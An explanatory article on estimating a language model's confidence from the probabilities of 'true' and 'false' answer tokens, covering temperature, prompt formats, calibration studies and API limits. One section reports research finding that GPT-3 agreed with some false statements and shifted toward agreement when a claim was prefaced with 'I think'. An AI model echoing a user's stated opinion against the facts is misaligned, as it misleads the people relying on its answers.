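# Reading a language model's confidence from its true-or-false answers

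## A true-or-false question put to GPT-3

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. Chatbots use these probabilities to write, and researchers can use them to gauge a model's confidence. If the text ends by asking whether a statement is true, the probability of "true" or "false" as the next word indicates how confident the model is in that answer. This method requires only the probabilities, which some companies show to their users, and no access to the model's inner workings.

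*Beliefs and Dispositions in Language Models and Ourselves*, an August 2022 post on a personal blog, gives a small example. The blogger prompted GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had opened to outside users in 2020, with three sentences claiming that polar bears are equatorial animals, avoid snow and live only on tropical islands such as Hawaii. GPT-3 continued in the same vein, adding that the bears enjoy sunbathing and coconuts, that they are closer to weasels than to other bears, and that their scientific name is *Ursus tropicalis*.

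The blogger then put the paragraph in quotation marks, typed "The passage above is" after it, and looked at the ten words GPT-3 was most likely to put next. The word "false" had a probability of 86%, and "inaccurate" and "incorrect" had 3% each. The words "wrong" and "FALSE" were lower on the list.

GPT-3 had just added the coconuts to the story, but it was now much more likely to call the story false than true. It was predicting text both times, so the two responses conflict less than they seem to. Text that begins with three sentences about tropical polar bears is likely to continue in the same way. When the text instead quotes a passage of that kind and adds "The passage above is", the next words are likely to be a verdict, and people who write verdicts on such passages mostly call them false.

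### How the text becomes percentages

GPT-3 predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*, by Latitude, the games company that built the text adventure *AI Dungeon* on GPT-3, puts the vocabulary at around 50,000 tokens. "Paris" with a space in front of it is one token and "Paris" without the space is another, while the rarer lowercase "paris" with a leading space takes two tokens, "par" and "is". "False" and "FALSE" had separate lines in the blogger's list because the model treats them as different items, each with its own probability.

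For every token in the vocabulary the model computes a raw score, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A short calculation turns the logits into probabilities: raise the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divide each result by the sum of all of them. If *z* stands for a logit, the probability of token *i* is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A university exercise, *Exploring Language Models*, has students calculate probabilities by hand for two words with logits of 0.1 and 0.2. Raising e to each logit gives about 1.105 and 1.221, and dividing each result by their sum gives 47.5% and 52.5%. GPT-3 does the same over its whole vocabulary to get each token's probability. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the gaps between logits matter. We can therefore calculate from the blogger's figures that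 the logit of "false" was about 3.4 higher than that of "inaccurate", but not what either logit was.

OpenAI's programming interface (API) reports token probabilities as natural logarithms. A probability of 86% becomes about −0.15 and 3% becomes about −3.5, so values closer to zero mean more likely tokens. In a primer on the API, the software company Scott Logic (2021) explains that finding the probability of a whole sequence requires multiplying many small numbers, and logarithms let one add instead.

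The text that a model adds to a prompt is a completion. To write one, the software picks a token from the list, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. In Scott Logic's example, the prompt "Once upon a" leads the model to give "time" a probability of 96.45%, "Time" 0.67% and "midnight" 0.31%, and the interface shows only the top few tokens. According to the primer, the same text always leads to the same probabilities, and any randomness enters afterwards, when the software picks a token. In the polar-bear test, only the first token of the completion mattered.

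None of this required programming, because OpenAI ran a web page called the Playground where people could type to its models directly. When the communications company Twilio published *The Ultimate Guide to OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model* (2020), users still had to apply for access. By the summer of 2022 they needed only an email address, a phone number and residence in a supported country, according to Willison's *How to use the GPT-3 language model* (2022). The user typed into a large text box and pressed a button, and the completion appeared in the same box against a green background.

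A setting called "Show Probabilities" displayed the probabilities. When it was on, the page shaded each word of the completion by how likely it had been, and clicking a word opened a list of the candidates for that position. In Twilio's example, the word "written" had only a pale background because it was not the most likely candidate. The list showed that "pages" was, but random sampling had selected "written" instead.

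It is less clear how the blogger got the polar-bear figures. The blogger mentions a top ten, but a user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Accessing probabilities of all tokens in a response* mentions seeing the top five options in the Playground. The Playground page may have changed, or the blogger may have used the API, but the post doesn't show which.

### The number, the word and the fact

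The polar-bear example contains a probability, a word and a fact, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

GPT-3 computes the 86% probability of "false" before the software picks a token. The temperature setting controls how much chance enters into that pick. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so it would print "false" at 86%, and also at 40% if no other token were more likely. Someone who sees only the printed word cannot tell these cases apart. The passage is false because polar bears live in the Arctic, and it would still be false if GPT-3 had given "true" a probability of 99%.

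*Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground*, written shortly before OpenAI took that version of the page off its menu in January 2025, describes a later experiment. A successor of GPT-3 completed a sentence about the height of Mount Bartle Frere in Australia. A 2016 satellite-based survey measured the mountain at 1,611 metres, but some government websites still give an older figure, 1,622. After "1," the model gave "611" a probability of 75.29% and "622" a probability of 23.68%. At temperature 0 the page would print the right height every time, with no sign that the model had given the outdated figure nearly a quarter of the probability.

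The author then tested GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, which gave "611" a probability of 99.3%. But when a sentence about having 1,622 dollars in the bank came before the question, "611" fell to 32.1% and "622" rose to 67.9%. At temperature 0, GPT-4o would now give the wrong height for the mountain every time. An answer that never varies therefore doesn't prove that the model is right, or even that it is confident.

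The 86% is also the probability that the next token is "false", which differs from the probability that the passage is false. "Inaccurate" and "incorrect" express much the same judgement, and adding them brings the total to 92%. The remaining 8% covers all other continuations, including "wrong" and "FALSE". The blogger does not report a figure for "true", but it ranked below the top three, so its probability was at most about 3%. The quoted text also makes several claims, about habitat, diet, ancestry and Latin names, and a single "false" has to cover them all.

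One example cannot show whether the 86% was well calibrated. A model is well calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 70% of the statements it gives a 70% probability of being true are true. The polar-bear passage is false, so a model that gave "false" a probability of 60% or 99% would also have been right. Testing the 86% would require many passages already known to be true or false. Among those to which the model gives about an 86% probability of being false, roughly 86 in 100 should be false.

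*Beliefs and Dispositions in Language Models and Ourselves* cites research of that kind but mistakenly credits "GPT" with doing fairly well in it. In the cited paper, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested models built by their own company, Anthropic, with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). The larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, provided that the format was right. In the multiple-choice format that worked best, the prompt listed the options, whereas the blogger's prompt left the ending open.

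Given the paper's results, it is reasonable to suppose that GPT-3's 86% carried some information, although the paper did not measure GPT-3. The blogger also acknowledges having picked a passage that hardly anyone could get wrong. The post was mainly about whether GPT-3 has beliefs, which calibration alone would not answer.

### Which GPT-3 was it?

The post says only "GPT-3", and in August 2022 that name covered several models of two rather different kinds.

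A base model, such as the original GPT-3, has learned only to predict the next token of text. GPT-3 learned from a large collection of internet text, and OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) acknowledges that learning to predict such text is not the same as learning to do what a user wants. A tuned model is a base model trained further, for instance to follow instructions. Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, gives an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, the base model might start on theories of gravity and the Big Bang, as though filling in a random web page. The tuned version, InstructGPT, replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back.

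The best-known way of tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it to GPT-3 with 40 contractors in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The contractors wrote examples of good replies, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these examples. Next, the contractors ranked different replies to the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a separate reward model, whose score for a reply predicts how much people would like it. Finally, the researchers adjusted the tuned GPT-3 so that its replies earned higher scores.

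A tuned model has the same network design as the base model, so it still computes logits and token probabilities that can be read in the same way, but tuning has changed their values. In a base model, 86% for "false" is the model's estimate of how likely the text is to continue with that word. In a model tuned by RLHF, the figure also reflects what the contractors preferred to read, which may not agree with that estimate.

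Both base and tuned models were available when the blogger ran the test. OpenAI had made its tuned models the default on the API in January 2022. *Using GPT-3 to augment human intelligence*, an essay written between March and August of that year, lists text-davinci-002, a tuned model, as the default in the Playground. *Partial network outage* (2022), an entry on OpenAI's status page, confirms that this model was in service on 12 August, apart from a 45-minute failure. The largest of the original base models, davinci, was also still available. Text-davinci-002 is the likelier source of the 86% because it was the default, but which version the blogger used is unknown.

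OpenAI trained the default model, text-davinci-002, to imitate replies written by people and replies from earlier models that human raters had given top marks. This is further training on human judgements, but it is not RLHF because it doesn't use a reward model or adjust the model towards higher scores. Users widely assumed that the model was a product of RLHF until *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrected the mistake. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* makes the same distinction between this model and its successor, text-davinci-003, which did go through RLHF. If the blogger used the default, the 86% came from a model that had been tuned without RLHF.

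Nobody outside OpenAI can now settle the matter by running the prompt again. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* announced that the company would withdraw davinci, text-davinci-002 and the rest of that generation on 4 January 2024. It named gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as the replacement for the tuned models and davinci-002 as the replacement for the larger base models. According to OpenAI's *davinci-002* page, that model is not trained to follow instructions. Running the prompt on either replacement would produce a percentage for a different model.

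Turning a single percentage into a confidence that someone could rely on takes several steps. The prompt has to make clear which answers count, and the probabilities of each answer's various spellings have to be added together. The next steps are to account for temperature and check the resulting numbers against questions with known answers. Tuned models need further work because they can be overconfident or decline to answer. It is worth asking whether the number shows anything that deserves to be called belief only after all of this is done.

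## Writing the prompt and reading the answer tokens

The polar-bear test was easy to read because a single word received 86% of the probability. For less obvious statements, the model divides the probability more evenly, so the result depends a good deal on how the prompt ends and which tokens count as answers. The method has five steps: pick a claim, end the prompt where the verdict must come next, fetch the log-probabilities, add up the probabilities of the different forms of each answer, and divide each sum by the total for both answers.

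### From a claim to a percentage

The claim should be a single statement that someone can check, such as "Polar bears live only on tropical islands", which anyone can look up in an encyclopedia. "Polar bears are dangerous" is less suitable because people use the word "dangerous" loosely. If a model gave "true" a probability of 60%, the figure might only reflect that looseness, and nobody could say for certain which answer was right.

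The prompt has to end where "true" or "false" is the natural next word. For a base model, it could be the statement, the question "True or false?" and then "Answer:" on the last line. The colon should be the final character, because the usual token for "True" starts with a space and is an unlikely continuation of a prompt that already ends in one.

Chat models begin a new reply instead of continuing the user's sentence, so the prompt should ask for the single word "True" or "False". The first token of the reply is then the one to read. If the model opens with "This statement is", the verdict comes a few tokens later, and the first token carries little information about it.

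The third step is to fetch the log-probabilities. According to *Create chat completion*, a reference page for one of OpenAI's programming interfaces, a programmer can request up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. Raising *e* to the power of a log-probability converts it to a probability. If a token such as "true" isn't among the 20, it still has some probability, at most that of the last token listed. When the model outputs a token outside the top 20, the interface reports its log-probability as −9999.0, a placeholder that should not be used in calculations.

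The fourth step is to add up the probabilities of each answer's variants. "True", "true" and "TRUE", each with and without a leading space, count towards the same answer. Synonyms such as "correct" and "accurate" can also count towards "true", and "incorrect", "inaccurate" and "wrong" towards "false". It is best to choose the list of variants before looking at any results. The list has to leave out tokens that don't settle the verdict, such as "not", which could begin "not true" or "not false".

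With P(true) and P(false) standing for the two sums, the last step is

$$\text{confidence that the claim is true} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{true}) + P(\text{false})}$$

The denominator is the answer mass, the total probability on tokens that count as an answer. Reports of the confidence should include it. If "true" has a probability of 72% and "false" 18%, the confidence is 80% and the answer mass is 90%. If "true" has 0.8% and "false" 0.2%, the confidence is still 80%, but the answer mass is 1%, so the 80% is only the relative probability of two words that the model was very unlikely to write. Such a low answer mass usually means that the prompt didn't set up a true-or-false answer, or that a tuned model was about to decline to answer.

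OpenAI's interface lets a programmer add a fixed amount to the logits of chosen tokens, and OpenAI notes that adding an amount like 100 to a token should make the model select only that token. Adding 100 to both "true" and "false" leaves the gap between them unchanged, so the model will print one or the other in the proportions that the formula gives. This shortcut hides a low answer mass, because the printed replies would look the same whether the answer mass had been 90% or 1%.

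For the polar-bear passage, *Beliefs and Dispositions in Language Models and Ourselves* gives a total of 92% for three words meaning "false" but no figure for "true", so we can only compute a lower bound on the model's confidence that the passage is false. "True" and all its synonyms had at most 8% between them, so that confidence was at least 92%.

### Four ways to ask

The polar-bear prompt was a free completion, which lists no permitted answers and lets the model continue with any word. Such a prompt reads like ordinary text, which suits a base model, and contains no answer labels that might sway the result. The drawback is that the model can express the same judgement in many ways.

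Kevin Lacker found that GPT-3 answered absurd questions as though they made sense. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI then added two examples to the prompt and an instruction to reply "yo be real" to nonsense. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* describes a 2020 test of this approach with the Playground's probabilities switched on. After the question "How many bonks are in a quoit?", "yo" had a probability of 35.91% and "A", the runner-up, had 17.50%. When "A" was typed in by hand, the completion was that a quoit has two bonks.

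The author concluded that GPT-3 was "pretty sure" the question was nonsense, since "yo" was twice as likely as "A". But the two tokens together had only 53.41% of the probability. Dividing the 35.91% for "yo" by this total gives a confidence of 67%, which assumes that every ordinary answer would begin with "A". That is probably false, because GPT-3 had answered the same question under Lacker's prompt with a sentence beginning "There are". If all the remaining probability belonged to ordinary answers, the confidence in "nonsense" would be 36%. The prompt had fixed the wording of only the "nonsense" answer, so the answer mass could not be worked out from the top two tokens.

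Ending the question with "[Yes/No]" specifies the wording of both possible answers. In February 2023 a forecaster used this format to ask GPT-3 whether Vladimir Putin would be President of Russia at the end of the year, and proposed comparing the probabilities of the tokens "Yes", "yes", "No" and "no". A single request gives these probabilities, so there is no need to ask a hundred times and count the replies. The format is natural for everyday questions but works badly with negative ones. For example, "no" in reply to "Don't polar bears live in the Arctic?" can be hard to interpret. A forecast also can't be checked until the date arrives. The forecaster judged GPT-3's probabilities mediocre overall and stopped refining the prompts.

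The forecaster had also considered comparing two whole sentences, one saying that Putin will be president and one saying that he will not. If the first were nine times as probable as the second, the reading would be 90%. But the negative sentence has an extra word, and each extra word multiplies a sentence's probability by a number below one, so the longer sentence tends to score lower whatever the facts are. Asking for a one-word verdict avoids this because the sentence becomes part of the prompt and the model scores only the verdict.

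Kadavath and colleagues used lettered options. Adapted to polar bears, their true-or-false prompt would look like this:

```
Question: Where do polar bears live?
Proposed Answer: Only on tropical islands
Is the proposed answer:
(A) True
(B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

The model only has to answer "(A)" or "(B)". It sees both options before it chooses, and each one corresponds to a single token, so there is no need to add up the probabilities of synonyms. Kadavath and colleagues considered it crucial that the model sees the options first. Without them, they would not expect well-calibrated probabilities, because different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", would split the probability between them. Some models, however, split "(A)" into a bracket and a letter. For those models, the prompt should end with the opening bracket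 so that the letter comes next.

A true-or-false question also requires a model to assess whether an answer is correct in itself, not just better than the alternatives. A model asked to choose the first president of the United States from Barack Obama, George Washington and Michael Jackson can find the answer by comparing the three, but it can't do that when shown only "George Washington". The researchers first tried to get models to make this kind of judgment by replacing the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply, and even their largest model chose the new option too rarely. Putting 5 or even 20 worked examples in the prompt did not fix this. It is therefore worth testing an option such as "(C) Cannot say" before adding it to a true-or-false prompt.

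The same prompt can be used to judge the model's own answers. The researchers asked a question, let the model write an answer at temperature 1, and put that answer into a second prompt as the proposed answer. P(True) is their name for the probability of "(A) True" in the second prompt. This method can give a confidence for open questions, where there is no statement to judge until the model has written one.

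Models are worse at judging their own answers than answers that people wrote. A model already rates its own answers as plausible, so the true and false ones are difficult to tell apart. With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was typically close to 50%. Models of every size were better at sorting smaller models' answers into right and wrong than their own. Showing the model five of its answers to the same question before asking about one of them improved results on all the short-answer tasks, but helped less with long answers such as computer programs and worked maths problems. In the paper's example, the question is who was the third US president. The prompt lists five "brainstormed ideas" (James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Jefferson again and George Washington), followed by the question of whether James Monroe is right.

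The lettered format is a sensible starting point for a statement someone else wrote, because it fixes in advance which tokens count as answers. But the evidence for it comes from Anthropic's 2022 models, so a newer model needs its own comparison of formats.

### Checking for label, wording and consistency errors

A model may favour one label regardless of the statement. When the options are lettered, swapping them can reveal this bias. If "True" gets 80% as option A and 60% as option B, the model favours either the letter A or the first option, and the average of 70% is a better measure of its confidence than either figure.

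A model may also prefer the word "True" itself, and swapping the letters can't reveal this because the preference moves with the word. In 2021 Zhao and colleagues proposed checking for such a bias by running the same prompt with a content-free entry, such as "N/A", in place of the statement. Since there is nothing to judge, an unbiased prompt should give each answer about 50%. If "True" gets 70% and "False" 30%, one can divide later readings by these figures and rescale the results to add up to 100%. A reading of 80% for "True" and 20% for "False" would become 80/70, or 1.14, and 20/30, or 0.67, which rescales to 63% for "True". "N/A" may have associations of its own, so it is safer to average over several such entries.

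Another check is to average the probability of "True" over a set of statements, exactly half of which are true. Kadavath and colleagues built such a set by taking each question's correct answer and one random incorrect answer. The average should be about 50%. An average of 65% would suggest a general bias towards "True", even if no single probability looked odd.

Worked examples in the prompt can also bias the answers. In the nonsense test, the author asked "How does a computer hard drive work?" and GPT-3 replied "yo be real", with twice the probability of the runner-up. Both example questions beginning with "How" were nonsense. After the author added two sensible "How" questions, about changing a tyre and how a radio works, GPT-3 answered the hard-drive question properly and "yo" dropped out of the top ten.

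Some accidental cues remained after the repair. The examples still included a nonsense question about rainbows and Hawaii, and GPT-3 labeled "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?" as nonsense. It did the same with "Where do people learn to play piano?", which resembled an example about rocks learning the piano, but it answered "How do I learn to play piano?" with "Practice." It correctly classified 14 of 15 nonsense questions and 29 of 36 sensible ones. Five of the seven errors on sensible questions involved information that GPT-3 could not have had, such as the password to Larry Page's email. "Yo be real" seems to have covered both "this is nonsense" and "nobody could answer this", so its probability did not measure either one separately.

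The wording of the question can change the answer even when the prompt contains no examples. *Reliability Check* (2023) examined how GPT-3's responses vary with the topic and the prompt. The University of Waterloo's *Large language models validate misinformation, research finds* lists the four wordings used. Two asked whether a statement was true, one of them adding "in the real world". A third addressed the model as a rational being that believes in science. The fourth put "I think" before the statement and asked whether the speaker was right. GPT-3 agreed with 4.8% to 26% of the incorrect statements, depending on their category. Aisha Khatun, the lead author, reported that slight changes in wording could reverse an answer and that "I think" made GPT-3 more likely to agree with false statements.

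Rewording a claim can flip the model's answer even when its confidence barely changes, as when the probability of "true" falls from 51% to 49%. If the probability falls from 90% to 10%, the wording has a large effect and neither reading deserves much trust. Comparing the probabilities across several wordings distinguishes these cases, but the wordings should all ask the same thing. "Do you think I am right?" also reveals the user's opinion, so it belongs in a separate test of whether the model shifts its answer toward that opinion.

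Finally, one can ask about the claim's negation. Exactly one of the two is true, so their probabilities of "true" should sum to 100%. If a model gives 80% to "Polar bears live only on tropical islands" and 40% to "It is not the case that polar bears live only on tropical islands", the sum is 120%, so the model is biased towards answering "true". The 40% implies a probability of 60% for the original claim, and averaging that with the 80% gives 70%. However, a large gap between the two estimates is better treated as a warning than averaged.

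The negation has to be exact. "Polar bears live only on tropical islands" and "Polar bears live only in deserts" are both false, so their probabilities need not sum to 1. Negating a passage with several claims is awkward because the negation is true if any one of the claims is false. Passing the test doesn't make a reading correct. A model that gave 50% to every statement would pass, and so would one that gave 90% to a false claim and 10% to its negation.

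Testing every combination of two option orders, three wordings, and the claim or its negation takes twelve requests per claim. The spread of the twelve results shows how much the confidence depends on how the question is asked.

### What OpenAI's models still return

All this requires log-probabilities, which OpenAI's most capable models no longer supply. These reasoning models write hidden reasoning before they reply. A setting called reasoning effort controls how much they write, and on some models its lowest value, "none", turns the reasoning off. OpenAI's 2026 guide *Using GPT-6* tells programmers to remove log-probabilities from their requests unless the effort is "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna support "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not.

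GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are therefore the models in that guide that still suit the method. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, both use medium reasoning effort by default, so the programmer has to select "none". The newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol don't accept "none", according to the same guide. If the rule for GPT-6 also applies to them, they don't return log-probabilities.

The best evidence for the models just before these comes from users. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* gives "none" as the default for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. In the developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user found that both models returned the log-probability of the printed token but produced a server error when the user requested two or more candidates. GPT-5.1 returned up to five. Another user later got GPT-5.4 to accept a request for 20 candidates, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

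| Models | Can reasoning be switched off? | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | No | Probably not |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Yes | Allowed with reasoning off |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | Yes | Yes in users' tests, with errors for some requests |

The number of candidate tokens the interface reports matters because the formula needs the probabilities of both answers. If the interface reports only that the printed word, "False", had a probability of 86%, "True" could have had anywhere from 0% to 14%. At temperature 1, one can repeat the request until the model prints "True" and read its probability then, but if that probability is 3%, this would take about 33 attempts on average.

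Forcing the model to reply in a fixed data format can also make the log-probabilities unavailable. A user in another forum thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, reports that GPT-5.1 returned an empty list in this case, while GPT-4.1 filled it in. GPT-4.1 won't be an alternative for long, because OpenAI has announced that it will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on 14 January 2027.

A user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* traces the restriction on reasoning models back to o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024. Even if OpenAI lifted the restriction, the probabilities would mean something different, because a reasoning model writes out its working before it answers "True" or "False", and the probability of that last word depends on what the working concluded. A model could conclude "False" in one attempt and "True" in the next, and assign the final word a probability near 1 both times.

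If the interface returns log-probabilities, it is unclear whether it calculates them before or after applying the temperature. OpenAI's reference page lists a temperature range of 0 to 2 and a default of 1, but not the order of these steps. Keeping the default is safest because dividing the logits by 1 leaves them unchanged, so the order makes no difference.

Anyone who needs another temperature can check whether the interface applies it before calculating log-probabilities by sending the same prompt at 1 and at 0.5. Halving the temperature doubles the gaps between logits. In the polar-bear test, the log-probabilities of "false" and "inaccurate" were about 3.4 apart, so at 0.5 the gap would grow to about 6.7 if the interface applied the temperature first. An unchanged gap would suggest that the interface reports the original values, but it could also mean that the setting had no effect, which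 one user in the thread on GPT-5.2 suspects may happen with GPT-5.1 and later models. If a model's weights are public, whoever runs it can read the logits for the whole vocabulary and apply the temperature afterwards.

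## What temperature does to the reading

Software that writes text with a language model does not have to pick tokens in the proportions that the model computed. It can first divide every logit by a number T, the temperature, which changes the probability of token *i* to

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At T = 1 this is the ordinary formula. A lower temperature widens the gaps between the logits, so the most likely tokens gain probability, and a higher temperature narrows those gaps. The name comes from statistical physics, where the same formula gives the probability that a system is in each of its possible states.

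### The formula for two answers

Log-probabilities don't reveal the logits themselves, but Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that they are enough to work out the effect of temperature. Dividing a logit by T is the same as raising $e^z$ to the power 1/T. Each token's probability is its $e^z$ divided by a sum that is the same for all tokens, and this sum cancels out of the new formula. If "True" has probability *p* and "False" has the rest, the result is

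$$p(T) = \frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}$$

The calculation is easier with odds, the probability of "True" divided by that of "False". A probability of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds, giving 5.44, or a probability of 84.5%. Lowering it to 0.2 raises the original odds to the fifth power, giving about 69, or a probability of 98.6%.

| Probability of "True" at T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.2 |
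|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55.1% | 69.2% | 88.4% |
| 70% | 60.4% | 84.5% | 98.6% |
| 90% | 75.0% | 98.8% | 99.998% |

As the temperature T approaches 0, the probability of the more likely answer approaches 100%. At exactly 0, the formula would divide by zero, so software picks the most likely token instead. As T grows, both answers approach 50%. If both start at exactly 50%, they stay there at every temperature.

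A real vocabulary has far more than two tokens, and a high temperature evens out the probabilities of all of them. If "True" has 70%, "False" has 28%, and 50,000 other tokens share the remaining 2% equally, then at T = 2 the other tokens would have about 96% between them, and the software would print "True" or "False" only about 4% of the time. In practice the remaining probability is spread less evenly, but the example shows why text sampled at a high temperature can turn into gibberish. The table would still give the right share of "True" among the replies that were either "True" or "False".

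Temperature can also distort the reading when an answer has more than one spelling. Suppose that at T = 1 "True" has 30%, "true" has 25% and "False" has 45%. The two spellings of "true" total 55%, yet at T = 0 the software would print "False", the likeliest single token. At T = 0.5 their total would be only 43%. It is therefore best to add up the spellings at T = 1 and then apply any temperature to the totals.

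### Probability, frequency and printed word

Suppose a model that is well calibrated at T = 1 gives a 70% probability of "True" to each of 1,000 statements. About 700 of them are true. Sampling one answer per statement at T = 1 will produce "True" about 700 times. At T = 0.2 it will produce "True" about 986 times, and at T = 0 every time, but still only about 700 of the statements are true. Similarly, if a single statement is sampled repeatedly at T = 0.2, about 99% of the answers will be "True", although only about 70% of such statements are true.

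A low-temperature answer thus shows which side the model favours, but not how strongly. Reversing the formula could in principle recover the 70% from the frequency of "True" at T = 0.2, but there is a 24% chance that 100 replies would all be "True", which would make the calculation impossible. For a statement at 90%, the first "False" would take about 59,000 replies on average.

Whether a model can be "calibrated at low temperature" depends on how its confidence is measured. If someone reads the log-probabilities at T = 1 and uses T = 0 only to choose the printed word, the lower temperature doesn't affect calibration, because the word is chosen after the probabilities are calculated. This assumes that the interface reports the values from before the temperature step. But if the confidence is the frequency of "True" among low-temperature replies, a model that is well calibrated at T = 1 will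 no longer be calibrated. Those frequencies could match the facts only if the model was underconfident at T = 1 and the lower temperature happened to correct this.

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) asked a model with 8 billion parameters 296 forecasting questions, ten times each at each of ten temperatures between 0.2 and 2.0. As the temperature rose, the share of replies that gave the most common answer fell from 66% to 30%, but accuracy stayed near 37% until the temperature passed about 1.6. The level of agreement at any one temperature was therefore a poor guide to the model's accuracy. The percentage confidence that the model wrote in each reply also stayed near 50% over the same range.

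*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) examined language models that grade the output of other models. Most of them were worst calibrated at temperature 0, where repeated replies hardly vary, and best calibrated at 0.7. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) warns that raising the temperature too far can cause the opposite error, making a model systematically underconfident. Sampling at T = 2 would make a statement at 70% in the table above appear to be at 60%.

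People often lower the temperature because they want test scores that don't change from one run to the next. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this. In the first of the paper's two true-or-false examples, the model's probability of giving the right answer is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If each question's score is that probability, the scores have a variance of 1/12. At T = 0 each score becomes either 0 or 1, and the variance triples to 1/4. By Miller's formulas, scoring one reply per question at T = 1 also gives a variance of 1/4, so lowering the temperature doesn't reduce the variance here.

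In Miller's second example the probabilities lie between 1/3 and 1, with an average of 2/3. Three quarters of them are above one half, so the model would score 75% at T = 0, compared with an average of 67% at T = 1. The T = 0 score would be repeatable, but it would not measure how the model performs at T = 1.

### Asking the same question many times

If the answer is a single token and the interface returns its log-probability, one request is enough. Otherwise, one can send the same prompt *n* times at T = 1, each time as a fresh conversation, and count how often the model answers "True". The typical error of the resulting share, its standard error, is

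$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For *p* = 0.7 and 100 requests, the standard error is about 0.046, so the estimate will usually fall between 61% and 79%. With ten requests it is 0.14, which is too large to distinguish a confident model from an undecided one. Reducing it to 0.01 takes 2,100 requests.

The GPT-4o experiment on Mount Bartle Frere included a check of this kind. The correct height had a probability of 99.3% and appeared in 494 of 500 replies (98.8%) at temperature 1. Chance can easily explain the difference.

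The formula is misleading when all the replies agree. If 100 out of 100 are "True", it gives an error of zero, but a model with a 97% probability of answering "True" would produce the same result about one time in twenty.

Repeated sampling is also useful for open questions, where different wordings of the same answer split its probability. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 replies per question at T = 1, grouped them by meaning, sometimes using another language model, and took the largest group's share as the confidence. For true-or-false questions, they accept the next-token probability as meaningful, since one token is the whole answer.

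In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used 100 replies per question, also at temperature 1, and grouped only those with matching text. They compared the frequency of the most common answer with how often it was correct. For every OpenAI model they plotted, more frequent answers were more often correct, and for o1-preview, frequency and accuracy were roughly equal.

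A third use is with reasoning models, where each sample must include both the reasoning and the verdict. Sarfati and colleagues studied this with a 32-billion-parameter forecasting model. When they forced it to answer without reasoning, the probabilities from a single run closely matched the frequencies from repeated sampling, with a correlation of 0.982. The single run also revealed plausible answers that never appeared in 50 samples. When the model reasoned first, the leading answer became more probable on two thirds of the questions. A log-probability read after one chain of reasoning may therefore indicate more confidence than the model had before it started reasoning.

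Counting a fixed answer, such as "True", is safer than counting whichever answer turns out to be more common. If a model is evenly split, the more common answer will make up 62% of ten replies on average, and 54% of 100 replies. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes an estimate without this problem, which takes one reply as the reference and counts how many of the others agree with it. According to the paper, agreement measures how strongly a model favours an answer, not the probability that the answer is correct.

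Fewer samples are enough when only the average over many questions matters. In Miller's example with evenly spread probabilities, asking each question twice instead of once reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and asking four times reduces it by half. Repetition can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the questions differ in difficulty, so after a few repetitions it is better to add questions.

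The best sampling temperature for calibration depends on the model and is not always T = 1. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) tested four models that interpret the internal activity of other language models. The temperature at which agreement best matched accuracy ranged from 1.0 to 2.0. Five examples with known answers were enough to find a good setting, and the paper recommends T = 1 when none are available. Ten samples gave most of the benefit of 20. Choosing a temperature from known answers is close to using temperature as a correction.

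### Temperature as a correction

Sampling temperature affects which token the software picks. Temperature scaling uses the same formula to adjust probabilities the model has already computed, without changing the printed text. Researchers look for the T that makes the probabilities best fit the correct answers on questions with known answers, then apply that T to the probabilities for new questions.

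*Calibrating the Confidence of Large Language Models by Eliciting Fidelity* (2024) raises the concern that good calibration often requires temperatures above 2, which might make a model's output too random. This is a problem for sampling, as the example with 50,000 leftover tokens shows. It doesn't affect a correction calculated from the probabilities of "True" and "False", because the software doesn't need to generate text at the corrected temperature.

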